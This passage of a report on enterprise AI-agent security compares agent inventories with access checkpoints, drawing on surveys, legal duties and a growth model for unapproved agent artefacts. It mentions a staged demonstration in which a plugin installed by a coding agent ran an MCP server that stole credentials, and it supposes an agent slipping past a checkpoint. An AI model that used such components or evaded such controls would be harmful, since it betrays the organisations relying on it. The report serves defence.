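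The retailer could not have answered that question from its checkpoint's log, which shows what agents asked the database to do but not which skills they had loaded. But an ordinary inventory might have failed too. The agent loaded the skill in the middle of a run, so a list of agent definitions from that morning would not have included the skill. A live list would also have been little help if most of the 12 runs had ended before anyone searched. CrowdStrike presumably found the runs because its sensor had recorded what the agents did.

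A second CrowdStrike demonstration is better evidence for keeping a list. Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin registered a local MCP server that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. An inventory built from MCP configuration files could identify every laptop with that server, even when no agent was running. Both demonstrations were staged, so the number 12 doesn't show how far a bad component would spread in a real company.

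Once a company has found the affected agents, it may want to stop any that are still running. This is the only use in the table that needs a live list, but the company can revoke the agents' credentials instead, which also disables any stolen copies of them. If the 12 agents share a key with 40 others, though, revoking it stops all 52. With a list that links agents to credentials, the company could at least see beforehand what else will stop working.

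### Removing abandoned agents

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

The 60-day figure includes some agents that are still in use. An agent that runs once a quarter goes about 91 days between runs, so it would count as dormant about a third of the time. The 180-day figure is a better estimate of how many agents are abandoned, although the results may not apply beyond Arrakis's customers.

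An abandoned agent is a risk because someone else may be able to start it, and it would then have all its old access. About a quarter of the dormant agents would respond to an unsigned webhook from outside the organisation, and in some cases anyone who knew the web address could make the agent run. 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's configuration.

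A checkpoint reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the damage such an agent can do. If an outsider starts the retailer's forgotten supplier agent, the agent presents its usual identity, and the checkpoint lets it do whatever the rules for that agent permit. The retailer could use the checkpoint's log to find and withdraw permissions that no agent has used for months. But the agent would still have access to, say, a marketing service with no checkpoint.

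For this purpose, the list needs to show each agent definition, its owner and its last run. A monthly review would be enough to find agents that have been idle for half a year, so the list doesn't have to be live. Getting agents onto the list is harder. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* points out that a company is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally took on.

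Even approved projects leave agents behind. In the EMA survey, companies had paused indefinitely or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots. Mascellino reports that many of these pilots had received credentials and access to production systems, and that nobody had cleaned them up.

### Finding who is responsible

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says of abandoned agents that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it." The Cloud Security Alliance says unclear ownership also slows the response to an incident, because the security team first has to find out who can change the agent and who should deal with the problem.

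Technical records can suggest who owns an agent but can't establish it. The person whose account started a run may only have clicked a button in a tool that another department built. Somebody has to accept responsibility, and the company has to update the entry when that person changes jobs. The list covers agent definitions, and the retailer has only three, so keeping it takes far less work than listing 600 daily runs.

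A checkpoint's log can show who was behind a request if the run presents its own credential, as run 312 did in the address example, but not if it uses a shared key. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026) lists shared keys as a reason organisations struggle to determine which agent acted and what data it reached.

It is unclear how common shared credentials are. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that they affect nearly two-thirds of companies' agent fleets. In the EMA survey, only 3% of respondents said their agents shared credentials or inherited them from users and service accounts. But EMA asked mainly about policy. Another 32.2% required a unique identity for each agent but didn't consistently enforce this, so some of their agents probably share credentials too.

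Some agents will never be on a company's list because they belong to its customers. Arkose Labs, a vendor that studies automated visitors to websites, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) also cites a February survey by Arkose of 300 business leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. A company has to rely on checking each of a visiting agent's requests, as the gym's booking system should have done.

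### Reconstructing what happened

An investigator who wants to know what an agent did last Tuesday needs logs from that day. A list of the agents running today would not help, and neither would a list of agent definitions on its own.

Many companies lack such logs. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents take actions no person has approved, while 49% can audit everything their agents do. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without approval and can't fully check afterwards what they did. In the EMA survey, just over 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

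The retailer can answer most questions about the protected database from the checkpoint's log, even questions about agents that nobody had listed. But the log doesn't show what an agent does with the data afterwards. If the analyst's script saves 100 customer records to a file and sends the file to a website, the checkpoint records only the first step. The retailer would need logs from the laptop or the network to see the rest.

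A list still helps an investigator interpret the logs. Suppose the database recorded that an identity called "supplier-02" read 3,000 records in March. The investigator has to find out which agent used that identity, who owned the agent, and what permissions it had in March, which may differ from its permissions today. An inventory that overwrites old entries can't show what the permissions were in March.

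Some supporters of listing also claim that inventories shorten incidents. Obsidian Security's *800+ risky agents per organization. Here are three steps to secure them* says a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, lasted eight weeks partly because there was no clear picture of what was running and what it could reach. This is plausible, but Obsidian sells security for agents, and good logs might have helped just as much.

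### Do unlisted agents multiply?

A company might tolerate a few hundred unlisted agents if the number were stable. Canale and Soulis argue that it may not be, because agents create scripts, automations and MCP servers that nobody has approved either. Some of these artefacts are agents themselves and can create more artefacts without anyone being involved.

Their model calculates the number of unapproved artefacts in the next month, X(t+1), from the number this month, X(t):

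X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

- A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents.
- ρ is the number of artefacts each of these employees creates a month with an agent.
- φ is the share of existing artefacts that are themselves agents.
- σ is the number of new artefacts each of those creates a month.
- δ is the share of artefacts that disappear each month, because the company retires them or because their users abandon them.

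If σφ, the rate at which artefacts reproduce, is lower than δ, the total eventually settles at ρN/(δ − σφ) after all N employees have started using agents. If σφ is higher than δ, the total grows exponentially, whatever the number of employees.

The next table applies the model to a company with 1,000 employees. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, each employee creates one artefact every two months (ρ = 0.5), and the results imply a reproduction rate of 10% a month (σφ = 0.10). The illustration compares retirement rates of 5% and 15%, and this report adds the 11% and 20% rows.

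| Share retired each month | Long-run number of artefacts |
|---|---|
| 5% | No limit; growth of about 5% a month, which doubles the total every 14 months |
| 11% | 50,000 |
| 15% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 |

In the same illustration, ordinary unapproved software, which doesn't reproduce, would settle at about 1,000. Even at a retirement rate of 15%, the company would therefore have ten times as many unapproved artefacts as before it had agents. Canale and Soulis conclude that companies also need to slow the creation of artefacts, for example by offering approved alternatives or restricting which MCP servers employees can install.

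Nobody has measured the parameters, so the table should not be read as a forecast. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any company is above the threshold. Even a rough estimate would require quite precise measurements, because raising the retirement rate from 11% to 15% cuts the long-run total by 80%. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating.

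Some evidence supports the first steps of the argument. Canale and Soulis cite figures showing that tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in a little over a year. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their organisation had passed up a software purchase because coding agents could produce the program in-house. These figures show that agents act more and that people build more with them, but not that the results reproduce.

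The model is most useful for thinking about retirement. It treats an abandoned artefact as gone, but in Arrakis's data, abandoned agents often still had valid credentials. The number of artefacts with access could therefore grow faster than the number in use. However, a company can retire some artefacts without finding them. If every key expires after 30 days unless somebody renews it, a forgotten automation that depends on one will stop by itself, but a script that uses the analyst's own login will keep running.

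### What official guidance recommends

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised organisations to use both lists and checkpoints. Their recommendations include the following:

- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates.
- Keep a trusted registry, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.
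- Limit each agent's permissions to what its task requires, and issue just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions.
- Verify identity and permission again at each request, through a central decision point.
- Keep comprehensive logs, and run agents where they can't write to those logs.

Under the second recommendation, the checkpoint would enforce the list. It would stop an unregistered agent that presented its own key, but not the analyst's script, which presents the analyst's login. Like a periodic scan, the periodic comparison can miss runs that last a minute, so it is better suited to agent definitions and identities.

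The agencies also suggest a third way to reduce the risk, using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Companies don't appear to be following this advice. Arrakis found that 70% of the agents it examined had at least one connection it classified as sensitive, although its definition is broad enough to include marketing platforms.

All of this is general guidance, and the document says it should not be treated as legal advice. It also says the relevant standards are still immature. It recommends aligning controls for agents with existing frameworks such as NIST's Zero Trust Architecture, and lists a European standard on baseline security for AI systems as further reading. Such standards are voluntary for a private company unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

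### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but the most relevant ones cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that ranked job applicants would probably be covered, but the retailer's address-correcting agent probably wouldn't.

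These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, sets out what organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to do. They must assign competent people to oversee each system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives. Public authorities must also meet registration duties.

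Article 26 doesn't require companies to list all their agents, but a company can't keep the logs of a high-risk system, or tell workers about it, if it doesn't know it has one. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies already have rules for keeping logs but often lack proof that the rules cover the right AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company therefore needs a reliable list of its high-risk systems, which may be short, and a separate record of what they did.

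A checkpoint's log would probably not satisfy the duty by itself, because the law refers to logs that the AI system generates. If a short-lived agent runs in a microVM that AWS destroys at the end of the session, the company also has to store the agent's logs elsewhere before then.

Canale and Soulis point out that an organisation subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, must already know which outside companies process personal data for it. An unlisted agent that sends customer records to a model provider can put the organisation in breach. A list of the AI services in use, which network logs can supply, might be enough to identify the provider without a list of agents.

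The AI Act also requires companies to help their employees develop AI literacy. Canale and Soulis think that telling employees about company policy when they use an agent would contribute to this. But they don't claim that a company is responsible under the Act for a tool that an employee uses without permission.

### The costs of finding agents

Looking for agents on employees' laptops means monitoring employees. Canale and Soulis discuss the rules in the EU and France, which are among the strictest. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis, usually its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees aren't really free to refuse. The employer must collect no more than it needs and tell employees what it collects. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that a sensor running every hour on every laptop also requires a formal assessment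 of its effects on employees' rights.

French labour law also requires companies with at least 50 employees to inform and consult the works council before introducing monitoring. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether something less intrusive would work.

Continuous telemetry is much more likely than an hourly scan to catch short-lived agents, but it also intrudes on employees' privacy. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only events that suggest an agent, such as a process that contacts an AI service and then starts a shell, and by deleting them after a short time. Logs at a checkpoint also record what employees do, so similar rules probably apply. But these logs cover only a few important systems, and a company can more easily justify recording who reads its customer database than recording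 every program an employee starts.

The company also loses analysts' time to false alarms. Canale and Soulis estimate that each one takes an analyst a few minutes. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 package installations a day that look like agents, a continuous rule based only on behaviour would raise 5,000 false alerts a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time employees. A rule that also identifies the service a program contacts would avoid most of this work.

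When the company responds to a detection by messaging the employee, a false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. Even correct messages can become a nuisance. Canale and Soulis's detector repeats its notice at every scan, including for approved tools, so an employee could see it eight times in a working day. They recommend running the detector without notices until the company has counted false alarms and completed its list of approved tools.

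Somebody also has to keep the detection rules up to date, because vendors rename products, move their settings folders and add network addresses. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis designed their catalogue, and until someone adds OpenClaw to it, their detector can find the product only through general rules.

Canale and Soulis warn that if a company blocks every unapproved agent it finds, employees will move to personal devices or web pages, where the company can't see them. They cite a model of how companies govern employees' own AI tools, in which a ban left almost as much risk as the basic measures it was compared with. They also cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI. The survey covered AI in general, but employees who hide a chatbot might well hide an agent too.

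A checkpoint creates less of this problem because it restricts access to data, not the choice of tool. If the analyst moves the script to a personal laptop, the script still has to pass the checkpoint to reach the customer database. The analyst could still export the data by hand and give the file to the script, so the rules have to allow legitimate work.

### How companies combine the two approaches

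Few advocates of either approach recommend using it alone. Obsidian wants companies to start with an inventory, but its programme also includes enforcement while agents run. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* recommends continuously discovering agents, mapping what each one can access, giving it only the privileges it needs and monitoring what it does. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), a summary of discussions at an event held by the identity vendor SailPoint, says attention has moved from discovering agents to acting on what is found. The proposed actions include assigning each agent a human owner, replacing standing access with just-in-time access, and placing controls outside the agent.

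Amazon appears to be combining agent discovery with access control. It was the first company to help CrowdStrike design its discovery product, and Columbus reports that Amazon's head of security, CJ Moses, wants enforcement to happen "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning". Moses also says that an agent should never have more access than the person operating it.

The EMA survey suggests that at most about a third of companies have both a reliable inventory of their agents and a check on each agent's permission at the moment it acts. Only 34.2% made that check, and the rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. The share with both is probably lower, since 47% lacked a reliable inventory. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

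VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 116 companies in July 2026. Its *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports that 65% enforced permissions, but only 18% isolated their highest-risk agents from other systems to limit the damage they could do. Only 8% did both, and 53% had experienced a security incident or near-miss involving agents.

These figures imply that 57% enforced permissions without isolating their riskiest agents, 10% isolated those agents without enforcing permissions, and 25% did neither. Isolation matters most when the other controls fail. If an agent finds a route around the checkpoint, isolation can limit what else it reaches, even if the agent is missing from the inventory. But a company that isolates only its riskiest agents has to know which ones they are, so it still needs some kind of list.

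The 18% is a rough estimate because the survey covered 116 companies, which may not be typical. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 26%. AInauten's *Studie zeigt Sicherheitslücke bei AI-Agenten* reports that the share was three in ten in another VentureBeat survey, of 107 companies. The answers also depend on what respondents count as isolation. Moses says containers "are not adequate as a security boundary for an agent", so a company that runs its riskiest agents in containers might answer "yes" to the survey and still not meet Amazon's standard.
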